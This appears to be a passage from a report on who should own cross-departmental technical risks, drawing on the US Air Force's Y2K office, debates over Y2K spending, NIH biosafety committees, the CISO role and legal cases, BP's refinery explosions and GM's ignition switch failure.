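The commander's accountability probably helped, because a department head who ignored the working group was ignoring a problem the commander answered for. But it can't be singled out as the cause, because the bases differed in other ways. Scott was next door to the headquarters of Air Mobility Command and often saw instructions early. Yokota was overseas, had older equipment and worried about whether Japan's power supply would hold. Haselkorn also has no measure of how well either group did its job, only the opinions of people who took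 part or watched.

Once Y2K was treated as a problem for commanders rather than a computer problem, one member of the communications group at Scott Air Force Base noticed that computer specialists stepped back from equipment and procedures they had previously looked after. Commanders could demand results but still needed the specialists to produce them.

### The central office

In mid-1998 the Air Force set up a temporary team, the Air Force Year 2000 Office, to coordinate Y2K work across the service. Computer staff had first raised the date fault about five years earlier at Cheyenne Mountain, an underground command centre. In 1995 only three people were working on Y2K for the Air Force as a whole, mostly by reading about what industry was doing, and they felt like "vacuum cleaner salesmen" when they took the problem to the leadership.

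Each command dealt with its own systems. In January 1998, GAO's *Defense Computers* found that the Air Force was still relying heavily on its component units to correct the Y2K problem. Leaders saw the need for central direction only as they learned how much the systems depended on one another, and by then each command had its own way of working.

No existing unit could easily have taken over the Y2K effort. The CIO's office was divided, because the CIO came from the side of the Air Force that buys systems and the deputy from the side that runs computers and networks. The buyers wanted to correct large systems centrally through contracts, while the network staff thought central developers did not understand conditions on the bases. The CIO's post was also largely advisory under the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, which created CIOs in federal agencies. According to the National Research Council,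 nobody had the perspective and authority to coordinate the effort until there was a temporary office headed by a general who was also a pilot.

The office was most useful for tests that crossed departments. It traced the systems behind a military task and looked for faults in both the systems and the links between them. In August 1999 the Air Force ran an exercise with dozens of aircraft at two bases. The office's director, Brigadier General Gary Ambrose, reported only minor failures, according to Nextgov's *Air Force passes Y2K test with flying colors* (1999). He was describing his own programme, so this is weaker evidence than an outside review.

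The Air Force's Y2K office never became the single source of instructions. It had about 18 months, and units already answered to other bosses. Headquarters did not sign some of the policies sent to it, and commands followed some of those anyway.

### What the Air Force lost when the office closed

Y2K forced the Air Force to find out what computer systems it had. Staff built one database of systems and another that recorded how those systems supported military tasks. An official at Air Mobility Command updated the inventory daily or weekly in 1999, but had not changed it since the new year. At the April 2000 workshop, a member of the Communications Agency offered the second database away, asking, "Do you guys want it?" Several people agreed that somebody needed it, but no unit had the money or staff to maintain it.

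The same happened to some of the rules and funding. One member of the Y2K Office said that nobody had planned what would happen to the office's policies, money or requirements. Ambrose turned down a promotion in February 2000 and chose to retire, as Murray (2000) reported in *Former AF Y2K head turns down promotion, will retire*. He thought the list of key systems had at least made the service closely examine how it used computers. The Air Force also kept a testing laboratory that it had expanded for Y2K.

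Haselkorn argues that the office should have had a permanent successor. Many organisations set up temporary offices because no existing department covered problems that ran between departments, and such problems continued after January 2000. Computer security, software updates and new systems shared by several units raised the same disputes about ownership. He also cites estimates by the Standish Group, a research firm, that American organisations would cancel 31% of their software projects and spend $81 billion on cancelled projects in 1995. These figures cover failures of every kind, so they do not show how many failures a permanent office would have prevented.

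After Y2K, the Air Force made its communications staff responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from attack, although Y2K had shown that such problems were not theirs alone. An officer who worked on information warfare thought this was the wrong choice, and complained that people were fighting the same battles again within months of the Y2K Office closing.

OMB's objection to a permanent federal CIO also applies here, since a standing office would have no common deadline to make people cooperate. Keeping a complete inventory is also expensive, and an official at Air Mobility Command warned that people stop updating information if nobody does anything useful with it. Haselkorn wrote most of the study before September 2001. By his account, the attacks that month ended the doubts about whether leaders would fund this kind of work, so the losses he describes may have been shorter-lived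 than the interviewees feared.

### Could a CIO own the space between departments?

Haselkorn proposes that the CIO own "the space between the parts". A department would keep any problem that lay wholly inside it. If a problem crossed departments, the CIO would own it and choose people from each department to manage it together, backed by the CIO's authority. The CIO would not own the systems themselves. Haselkorn thinks the most likely mistake is to treat a shared problem as if it belonged to one department.

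C2IPS is a good test case for this scheme. The central managers would keep running it and Yokota would keep using it, while the CIO would own the question of whether it worked properly with everything it connected to at Yokota. If a joint test showed that the base's old equipment garbled the dates, the central managers could say that the base should replace its equipment, and the base could reply that it had no money.

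To resolve a dispute over who owns a problem, the CIO would first need the right to declare it shared, even if each side insists it belongs to the other. The CIO would also need to know what was on the network. Air Force staff bought equipment with military credit cards and plugged it in without telling anyone in central management, and central managers often did not know which version of a program a base had installed.

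Money would matter at least as much. Bases regularly ignored orders that came without funding. At the workshop, one participant said their unit would not carry out a signed policy on rechecking software. Another had offered a new version for checking and was told the money had run out. A CIO who could not pay for Yokota's equipment, or make someone else pay, would have to rely on persuasion.

The power to disconnect a system or delay its release is the hardest to grant. Some managers hoped that commands would enforce the "certificate to operate" by refusing any software without one. But units could avoid such rules. US Transportation Command, which serves all the armed forces, ran its own network at Scott Air Force Base because it could not operate a travel system under Air Force rules. Emails between it and Air Force offices across the street had to leave the base and come back.

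A CIO with all these powers would fully own the risk, but the Air Force's CIO in 2000 had nothing close to them. The evidence from Scott suggests that the powers would have to come from higher up, because department heads there cooperated when their own commander had to answer for the result. A CIO without visible support from the head of the Air Force would probably have the same problem as the sergeant at Yokota, despite the higher rank.

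Giving the CIO more power could also lead to central orders that ignore local conditions, a problem that worries Haselkorn. In his example, a command wanted all its planes in the air at one minute past midnight on 1 January 2000, to show that they could fly. Staff at Yokota said they would not do it, because all their flying relied on handheld satellite navigation. Limiting the CIO to the links between systems is meant to prevent such orders, but repairing a link often requires changing the system at one end. In the C2IPS example, the only remedy might be new equipment at Yokota, and the CIO would then be telling the base what to buy.

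## Was the quiet rollover due to the way Y2K was managed?

Y2K can serve as a model for assigning other risks only if the way organisations managed it made a difference. People who defend it as a model tend to treat three claims as one: that the computers needed repairs, that central management got the repairs done in time, and that similar management would suit other risks. Someone can accept that the computers needed repairs and still doubt the other two claims.

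### What failed

Most of the known failures were minor. GAO described the best-documented ones to Congress in January 2000 and gave a fuller count of the faulty Medicare claims that September.

| Where | What went wrong | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | A ground station stopped processing data from intelligence satellites | Staff used backup procedures and restored it on 3 January |
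| US airports | Systems that warn of sudden shifts in wind failed at eight sites | They were back after 5 minutes at the quickest site and 2 hours 12 minutes at the slowest |
| Medicare claims | 872 senders submitted at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 | Medicare told its data centres to send such claims back |
| Medicare payments | A bank could not receive electronic payment files from six contractors | The contractors posted diskettes, and at least $50 million went out a day late |
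| US shops | More than 7,000 small merchants had not upgraded their card software | Customers got over 470,000 duplicate charges, most of them reversed by 26 January |
| British shops | About 5% of the card terminals supplied by banks looked four days ahead and failed before the new year | Banks had largely solved the problem by 30 December |
| Kazakhstan | A power station had no money to replace faulty systems | Staff ran a process by hand, with 250 devices to control at each power unit |
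| Sudan | Communications software between two banks failed | Messages arrived two days late |

The wind alerts came closest to a safety problem. The Federal Aviation Administration had no backup for them, and the failure could have affected flights if the weather had been severe.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) has the longest list of failures abroad, including a court system in Bari, Italy, that erased its 1999 data, a fault that cut power generation at a Ukrainian nuclear plant by 45%, and malfunctions at more than 15% of France's small businesses. The committee relied largely on news services and could not verify each report or be sure that Y2K was the cause. Sources also disagreed about how serious some faults were. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) put hiccups at two Spanish nuclear reactors at the critical end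 of an international list, while the Senate committee described the affected computers as non-critical.

The true number of failures is probably higher than reported, because nobody gains by publicising a fault they have already fixed. The committee noticed that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although news services had found many in those countries. But some failures came from the Y2K repairs. In Manatee County, Florida, they produced faulty utility bills, and 20,000 customers got correct ones a month late.

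### The case that most of the money was wasted

The economist John Quiggin had predicted an uneventful new year. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he cites estimates that Australia spent A$12 billion and the world as much as US$500 billion, and argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

Quiggin's main evidence is the countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Italians repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of Y2K work thought even those repairs inadequate. In November a British group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Little went wrong in any of them. Defenders of the spending suggested that such countries had too little technology to be vulnerable. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries relying on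 older machines should have had more trouble, since the fault was most common in old programs.

Small firms and schools that had not prepared also had few problems when they reopened in January. President Clinton's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which had worried about small businesses, later suggested that they had fixed their faults quickly without telling anyone. Quiggin took this as an admission that "fix on failure" had worked. Fix on failure means repairing a program only after it goes wrong, which is how organisations deal with most software faults.

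He also argues that the evidence was available by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000. But if failures are independent and one critical failure was expected in 1999, there was still a 37% chance of seeing none, and two more would have been expected in 2000. Also, programs that work with future dates fail early, whereas equipment that reads the current time fails when the date changes. The satellite ground station and the wind alerts stopped just after midnight Greenwich Mean Time, so the lack of critical failures in 1999 was a poor guide to them.

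Quiggin's explanation of the overspending is more relevant to who should own a risk. A manager who proposed fixing faults as they appeared had little to gain from being right and would be blamed if something important broke. A manager who proposed checking everything was safe whether or not the checks were needed, because a quiet new year would look like success. The threat of lawsuits, strongest in the United States, also encouraged managers to check everything.

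Naming one accountable owner could make excessive caution worse, as it seems to have done with the Air Force generals who would accept no Y2K risk. In Nextgov's *Lessons learned*, Tom Giammo, a former associate director at GAO, described a "total breakdown" in which agencies acted on emotion and ignored proper methods for weighing risks.

Quiggin proposes appointing an official sceptic, like the "devil's advocate" whom the Catholic Church once appointed to argue against candidates for sainthood. He also wants governments to evaluate such programmes afterwards. Australia's official account ran to 17 pages and did not weigh costs against benefits. He doubts that either proposal would have prevented the overspending, though they might have reduced it.

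Quiggin's 2005 article recommends vigorous repairs to critical systems and watchfulness elsewhere. In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, he accepts that programmers in large organisations were dealing with a real problem and succeeded. His complaint comes partly from his time on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports. It had no systems that depended on dates, but it was advised to check even its microwave ovens.

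### How defenders explain the countries that did little

The fullest reply comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), through which national governments shared information under United Nations auspices and with World Bank money. Its staff argued that late starters benefited from work others had paid for. In 1996, repairing business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998. Automated tools instead cut it to a few cents. Early starters had also searched power stations, lifts and telephone systems for vulnerable chips and found serious risks in only a few places, so late starters could go straight to those places.

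Sharing reduced the cost of preparing, but the centre's own figures show a large gap in spending between countries. Its index of what 50 countries had spent, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each, ran from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. One of the centre's explanations is greater dependence on computers, but the index already allows for the number of systems, so dependence can explain the gap only if each system cost more to repair in a heavily computerised country. That is possible, because such systems have more connections to check, but it probably doesn't account for a 159-fold difference.

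Multinational companies and suppliers did some of the work too. The Senate committee thought that outsiders had underestimated multinationals, which repaired systems at their foreign sites and influenced how well the host countries prepared. Software companies fixed products for all their customers at once. The supplier of the faulty card software said it had told users in February 1999 that they would need an upgrade. A shop that installed the upgrade did not have to find and repair the fault itself.

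The committee also found that some countries had done more to prepare than it appeared. Some made more repairs than expected in the last two months of 1999. Others switched to manual operation or put extra staff on standby, and many set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.

Testing removed other faults before the public noticed them. After the rollover, staff at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge site tested a nuclear material accounting system. One part had started writing four-digit years while the file-transfer software was still set up for two-digit years, so the transfer failed. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until they corrected the fault.

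In a reply to Quiggin's later article, a software engineer who had worked on systems for medical laboratories gave a good reason not to wait for such failures. Blood samples perish and some tests are urgent, so a breakdown would have created a backlog that laboratories could not easily clear. This is one person's account, and it concerns the kind of critical system that Quiggin agrees needed repair.

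Quiggin had two answers to the argument about late starters. If the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, one country's checks could not make another country's devices safe. And if waiting worked so well, Australia should have waited too. His point about devices is strong. Late starters mainly gained the knowledge that most devices did not need checking. According to the Senate committee, testing by late 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001% for embedded chips, compared with earlier forecasts of 2–3%. But waiting was riskier than he allows, because in 1996 nobody could count on cheap tools arriving in time. They arrived partly because other countries were already paying for repairs.

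### How far the evidence goes

There is good evidence that large, date-dependent systems needed repairs. Card software failed where merchants had not upgraded it, and Medicare's misdated claims came mostly from providers with old systems. No major bank was left unrepaired for comparison, so the size of the avoided harm is a matter of judgement. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) quoted John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, as saying that telecommunications and finance systems "would simply have not functioned". He was defending his own work, but the engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) also concluded that the repairs had made the outcome much better. The sceptics have a stronger case on embedded chips and most small organisations. The card fault also partly supports them, since more than 5,800 merchants had repaired their systems within three weeks.

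There is less evidence that central management got the repairs done in time. Federal agencies reported far more systems ready after responsibility moved to agency heads, but by then the deadline was closer and there was new money, so it is hard to isolate the cause. The Senate committee called the shift from technical staff to top managers in private companies a "crucial factor" and partly credited its own letters for that shift. GAO credited senior managers' attention, complete inventories and independent reviews, but did not compare agencies that had these with agencies that did not.

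Italy's experience shows that a country could avoid disaster without a strong central programme, at least if it could borrow other people's tools. The US government might not have been able to, because its systems were older and more connected and it started earlier. Central management probably sped up repairs in federal agencies, but it probably also led them to check many things that did not matter.

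The claim that Y2K-style management would suit other risks rests mostly on the opinions of people who ran Y2K programmes, and they disagreed.

### What made Y2K easy to assign

Y2K gave managers several advantages that most new risks do not offer:

- Everyone knew when the work had to be finished. Australia's Treasury pointed out at the time that this let firms plan around any disruption, as The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* recounts. Some programs failed earlier, but no manager could leave the problem to a successor indefinitely.
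- People understood the fault, and a complete repair was possible in ordinary software, though expensive. An organisation could therefore list its systems and name someone to repair each one.
- Staff could set a clock forward and see whether a system still worked. An executive who knew nothing about programming could ask how many systems had passed.
- The work would end. A department could lend its best people and take orders from outside, knowing that the arrangement was temporary.
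- No one was trying to defeat the repairs, and nearly every organisation had the same fault. Even competitors had reason to share what they learned, once Congress had given them some legal protection in October 1998.

Computer security has almost none of these advantages, and OMB made a similar point when it objected to a permanent federal CIO. Clay Hollister, the CIO of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, told Nextgov that the source and timing of a security threat were "vaporous", but still thought security needed attention from the top. Emory Miller of the General Services Administration went further and called for a single federal security chief on Koskinen's model.

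### What lasted

Y2K left many organisations with their first full list of their computer systems, and some with their first documentation of old programs. The lists lose their value if nobody maintains them, as happened in the Air Force when its Y2K office closed, but new equipment lasted longer.

Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006), in *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology*, studied Y2K spending by US companies in the Fortune 1000. Companies rarely publish what they spend on IT, but the Securities and Exchange Commission had told them to disclose their Y2K costs. On average, firms that spent more on Y2K had a higher market value. In industries where IT was changing how companies did business, they also had higher earnings later. The researchers attribute this to some managers using the deadline to replace old systems with ones that could connect their firms to customers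 and suppliers. They found no support for the idea that the gain was smaller when a firm's competitors also spent heavily.

The study weakens the claim that large companies wasted their Y2K money, but it does not cover governments or small firms. The benefit it describes came from better systems, so it provides little evidence of how dangerous the date fault was. The association is also suspiciously large. The same researchers estimated that each dollar of Y2K spending was associated with about $60 of market value in March 1999. Spending alone is unlikely to have produced that much, and the firms that bought new systems were probably also retraining staff and reorganising their work. The researchers also did not compare firms by who had been in charge of Y2K.

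Some of the relationships built during the Y2K work survived in government. By mid-2000, financial and telecommunications companies had set up centres to share information about computer attacks, organised by industry as the Y2K work had been. Medicare planned to keep writing directly to doctors and hospitals. Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's CIO, thought managers and technical staff would continue to work together because they had learned that their programmes would stop if the computers did.

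The clear line of responsibility did not carry over to security. The Clinton administration did not intend to appoint the security chief Miller wanted. On 29 February 2000, the day it disbanded, the Senate committee reported that 15 agencies shared the money for protecting critical infrastructure from attack and other threats. It found that nine congressional committees oversaw those agencies and that no single committee had authority over the whole problem.

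## What happened when other technical hazards went to a new officer or an existing department?

Unlike Y2K, most technical hazards have no end date, so an organisation has to make someone permanently responsible for them. It can create a new post or committee, or assign the hazard to an existing department.

Biology laboratories set up committees to review genetic engineering, and the banking group Citicorp hired a security chief after thieves broke into its computers. The oil company BP left explosion risks to its refinery managers, while General Motors (GM) passed the problem of a faulty ignition switch between engineers and committees for years. Three of these cases are well documented because something went badly wrong, so they are better evidence of how an arrangement can fail than of how often it does.

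### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium might pick up dangerous genes and escape. They agreed on voluntary precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, issued guidelines for this "recombinant DNA" research in June 1976.

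Under the guidelines, every institution that took NIH money for such research had to set up a biosafety committee. The committee needs at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution to represent local people, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The scientist who leads a project is responsible for running it safely, but must get the committee's approval before starting many kinds of experiment. For some work, a biological safety officer also inspects the laboratory. NIH can cut the funding of an institution that breaks the rules.

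At first, researchers wanted the committees to have very little say. Donald Fredrickson, who was director of NIH when he wrote *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, explains that scientists did not want local colleagues second-guessing their plans and preferred a small NIH office to interpret the rules for everyone. They were then annoyed at having to wait for NIH to approve every change to a project. Fredrickson also regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not consulted enough specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic.

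Correcting this took 30 months. The revised guidelines of January 1979 exempted many experiments, included a procedure for later changes, and began to return decisions to the institutions, where Fredrickson thought they belonged. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the national advisory committee gained 14 members, six of them from outside biology. A year later NIH relaxed the precautions for some experiments with the *E. coli* strain that about 80% of studies used.

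The best early check on the local committees was GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987). GAO surveyed the 312 committee chairs registered with NIH, and 261 replied. It concluded that the committees generally followed the guidelines. However, only 41% of public-sector committees had adopted emergency plans, which GAO considered compulsory, compared with 73% of company committees. The company figure may overstate compliance across the private sector, because only about half of the companies doing this research had registered a committee.

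The chairs were also describing their own work. GAO called the laboratories' safety record exemplary but did not credit the committees for it, because many scientists thought the technique carried little risk and the guidelines exempted much of the research.

The committees knew a great deal about genetics but much less about what altered organisms might do outdoors. Although 45% of chairs thought it important to have a member with an ecology background, only one committee had an ecologist. This became a problem when scientists started releasing altered organisms into the environment. A researcher at Montana State University did so without first telling the university's committee or the Environmental Protection Agency.

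About 76% of chairs would have kept outside members even if the rule had not required them, and about 70% agreed that these members raised local concerns and made the review of colleagues' work more impartial. But the outside members' most common background was genetic engineering, so many of them came from the same field as the researchers whose work they reviewed.

By 2008 many more laboratories were handling dangerous germs. A talk at Stanford University that year was subtitled "A System in Need of Overhaul", and its announcement, Stanford's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), mentions doubts about whether biosafety committees were doing their job. This is evidence of concern among specialists, but not of how many committees were failing.

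NIH made some changes before attempting a full rewrite. NIH (2024) gave committees and safety officers new duties for gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population. From June 2025 institutions had to publish the minutes of committee meetings, as NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* explains. In August 2026 the agency released a complete draft replacement for the guidelines, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), and took comments until 19 October. The draft would change several things that affect who answers for an accident:

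- The policy would cover laboratory research on any germ or toxin that can harm people, whether or not anyone has altered its genes.
- Each institution would have to tell NIH who is responsible for biosafety, and NIH would have to approve this statement at least every four years.
- A safety officer would be compulsory for work at the two highest of the four containment levels, and for gene drives. The officer would vote on the committee, inspect laboratories, and report violations to both the committee and the institution.
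- Institutions would have to tell NIH about serious incidents within 24 hours, and publish reports of minor ones too.
- One member, or a small group, could approve low-risk experiments for the whole committee. NIH (2026), a table of the proposed changes, confirms that the current guidelines forbid this.

Publishing every incident report could make laboratories slower to admit mistakes. NIH seems to have expected this, because it also proposed a separate centre to collect confidential reports of near misses. Those reports would not be used to punish an institution unless an organism had escaped or someone had been infected.

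The policy would still depend on NIH funding, so a company that receives none could ignore it. The campaign group Biosafety Now asked the agency to have the policy written into law and to make sure committees had enough resources, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026).

### The first CISO

In 1994 Vladimir Levin, a software engineer in St Petersburg, and several accomplices broke into the system that Citicorp's corporate customers used to move money. They transferred more than $10 million to accounts around the world. Citicorp said it recovered all but $400,000. The theft was a new kind of problem for the bank because it involved all the departments that looked after fraud, computers and customers.

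Citicorp responded to the theft by creating a new post and hiring Steve Katz from another bank, Morgan Guaranty. *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023), an obituary from the security professionals' body ISC2, describes him as widely regarded as the first chief information security officer (CISO). Katz recalled in Cybersecurity Ventures' *Backstory of the World's First Chief Information Security Officer* that he was told to build the best information security department in the world and prevent another such theft. After accepting, he learned that Citicorp would announce the theft a month after he started, and his wife told him that his reputation was over.

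The blog flyingpenguin argues that the post was a public relations invention to calm customers. The timing fits, and Citicorp certainly had a reason to show that somebody was in charge. But Katz stayed for six years, which is a long time for a post created only for publicity. Citicorp may have wanted both to reassure customers and to improve its security department.

In SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, Katz argued that security chiefs should talk to business leaders about the risk to the business, and that a businessperson who understood technology could do the job with support from the right specialists. On this view, the CISO is closer to an adviser than a risk owner. The CISO explains the risk and recommends what to do, while the head of a business decides how much risk to accept.

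### Should the CISO report to the CIO?

Many companies placed their new CISO under the CIO, and security specialists have argued about this ever since. One good reason for the arrangement is that most security work consists of changing computer systems, and the CIO controls the staff and budget for that. Another is that one boss can decide when the security team wants to close a hole and the network team wants to wait.

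The main objection to having the CISO report to the CIO is that the CIO has to deliver new systems quickly and cheaply, and security checks tend to delay them. A CISO who reports that a system is unsafe may be criticising a decision the CIO has just made, and the CIO can soften the message before it reaches the board. Moving the CISO under the chief executive, the CRO or the head of legal avoids this, but the CISO may then have less influence over the engineers who have to fix the problems.

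A 2002 US law, the Federal Information Security Management Act, required each agency's CIO to choose its senior security officer. New York's financial regulator let banks and insurers decide whom their CISO works for, but in 2017 it began requiring the CISO to report in writing to the board at least once a year. The board therefore hears about problems directly, and the CISO can keep working with the people who fix them.

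Some companies kept security under the CIO even after a major breach. The US retailer Target had no CISO when hackers took about 40 million payment card numbers in late 2013. The CISO it hired the next year reported to the CIO.

It is hard to tell whether either arrangement reduces break-ins. After an attack, companies often promote the CISO and raise the security budget at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison would not show which change helped. The dispute also matters for AI risk, which some companies are now assigning to the CISO.

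### Security chiefs in court

For more than 20 years, a CISO whose company was hacked might lose a job or a reputation but had little reason to fear being taken to court, until two American cases changed this.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer when hackers took the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers in 2016. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber's data security after an earlier breach. Sullivan's team treated the theft as a "bug bounty" case, in which a company pays people for finding and reporting security flaws. *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (Courthouse News, 2025) reported that the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements. Uber did not tell the FTC about the theft.

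A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and of concealing a felony, and a judge gave him three years' probation in 2023. His lawyers argued that the government had never before prosecuted an individual for how a company handled a security incident (MLex, *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction*, 2025). The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote that the verdict showed "the importance of transparency even in failure situations" (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). The case ended on 29 June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear it (*Order List*, 2026).

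Sullivan was also Uber's deputy general counsel (Daily Journal, *9th Circuit upholds conviction of former Uber security chief*, 2025). He was therefore responsible for preventing break-ins while being a senior member of the department that would normally advise on whether to disclose them. Combining the roles does not excuse the concealment, but it removed a colleague who might have objected.

The second case concerned SolarWinds, whose software many large organisations use to manage their networks. Russian state hackers hid malicious code in it, and the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, accusing them of telling investors only about general, hypothetical dangers while they knew of specific weaknesses. The SEC had never sued a security executive over such an issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to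 Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*.

In July 2024 a federal judge threw out most of the claims, which he thought relied on "hindsight and speculation", The Record reported. The remaining claims were mainly about a security statement on the company's website. Brown had not drafted that statement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*). On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims and cannot bring them again. It wrote in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

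Prosecutors charged Sullivan with hiding a theft from investigators, and the SEC sued Brown over what his company had told the public. Neither case made it an offence for a CISO to be hacked. But CISOs had reason to worry about the SolarWinds case, because they write down weaknesses so that other managers will pay to fix them, and the lawsuit suggested that those records could be used against them. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reported fears in the industry that CISOs would stop documenting problems. If they did, the managers with the power to accept or reduce a risk would know less about it.

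The SEC also required companies to disclose more about who is in charge than it had for Y2K. Under rules it adopted in July 2023, public companies must describe which managers or committees are responsible for cybersecurity risks, what expertise they have, and how the board oversees those risks.

### Explosions at BP's refineries

BP's Texas City refinery exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid while faulty instruments showed a safe level. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which caught fire. Those killed were contractors who were working in and around temporary trailers nearby and had no part in the restart.

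The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The Baker Panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, reported in January 2007 that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety and had wrongly taken their improvement as a sign that its processes were safe.

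Personal safety covers falls, burns, cuts and traffic accidents, which are common and usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety is a separate problem, that of keeping dangerous substances inside pipes and tanks. A failure can kill many people at once, but failures are so rare that a refinery can run for years on corroded pipes without anyone being hurt. If a refinery cuts injuries from 20 a year to 10 by persuading staff to hold handrails and wear goggles, its managers have made a real improvement but learned nothing about the condition of the pipes.

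At Texas City, the risk was placed with the wrong people. The refinery's managers had plenty of authority over the plant, and safety was clearly part of their job. But the panel found that BP had given them wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety. They also had to control costs and keep production going. BP had many staff who supported process safety, but no high-ranking process safety leader dedicated to refining. The managers were using the wrong measure of safety, and no one was senior and independent enough to tell them so.

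The panel's members did not work for BP, but BP paid for their work. They were asked to examine the company's safety systems and culture, and left the causes of the Texas City explosion to other investigators. The Chemical Safety Board examined those causes and reached a similar conclusion about injury rates. It also blamed years of cost-cutting, so a better measure alone might not have been enough.

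BP accepted the panel's recommendations and appointed a panel member to monitor progress for the board. Progress was slow in places. In October 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, proposed a fine of $87.4 million because BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix. The oil spill from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico began in April 2010.

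BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, then announced a new central safety division that September. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to him. The division had several powers that BP's earlier safety staff seem to have lacked, or to have had only in part:

- It set common standards for BP's operations around the world and audited whether they followed them.
- It placed its own specialists inside operating units, including refineries and exploration projects.
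- It could intervene in any of the company's technical activities.

This was an unusually strong second line in the three lines model. The overseers worked on site, which also addressed Thompson's worry that independent overseers lack inside knowledge.

The results are harder to judge. BP reported fewer serious leaks in the years after 2010, but the figures came from the company itself, and it sold Texas City and another large refinery in 2013. In September 2022 two workers died in a fire at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio. A central division with real powers probably helps, but it cannot guarantee that every refinery is safe.

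### The ignition switch at General Motors

GM sold about 2.6 million small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, stalling the engine and disabling the power steering and airbags. GM knew of stalling complaints for 11 years before it recalled the cars in 2014.

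GM first linked the faulty switch to at least 13 deaths, as MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reported. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM's board asked a former federal prosecutor, Anton Valukas, to find out why this had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. He found that engineers had classed the fault as "customer convenience". They thought a stalled car was annoying but the driver could still steer it. They did not realise that moving the switch also disabled the airbags, as quotations in GM Authority (2014) show.

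GM labelled the fault a matter of convenience, and that label determined who dealt with it and how much they would spend on it. GM would have had to consider a recall if it had labelled the fault a safety defect. As a convenience problem, the fault had to compete with other improvements on cost, and a manager could reasonably turn down an expensive repair for a mere annoyance.

The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* recounts that engineers took possible repairs to two committees in November 2004 and that neither acted. One of the committees existed partly to catch this kind of problem. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that it included engineers from many parts of the car because they should have been able to recognise when a fault in one part affected another. But its members were discussing a stalling complaint,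 and apparently nobody asked what else turned off when the ignition switch moved. GM had brought the right departments together but had not made any of them responsible for answering that question.

A Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal crash made the connection in a 2007 report. The report was in GM's files for years before the company's investigators understood its importance.

Meanwhile the engineer responsible for the switch had approved a stronger version, which went into later cars. GM's investigators struggled to understand why those cars did not stall and never compared the old switch with the new one, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. An expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took both switches apart in 2013 and found the difference.

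According to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*, Valukas wrote that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" but that he could not identify who had made the decisions. No one owned the risk. Employees called it the "GM nod" when everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing about it, and the "GM salute" when people crossed their arms and pointed at others.

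The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thought this account let GM off too lightly. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* pointed out that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls across the industry, and that GM had fought and lost a court case over whether losing power on the road was a safety defect. The group also complained that Valukas had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch.

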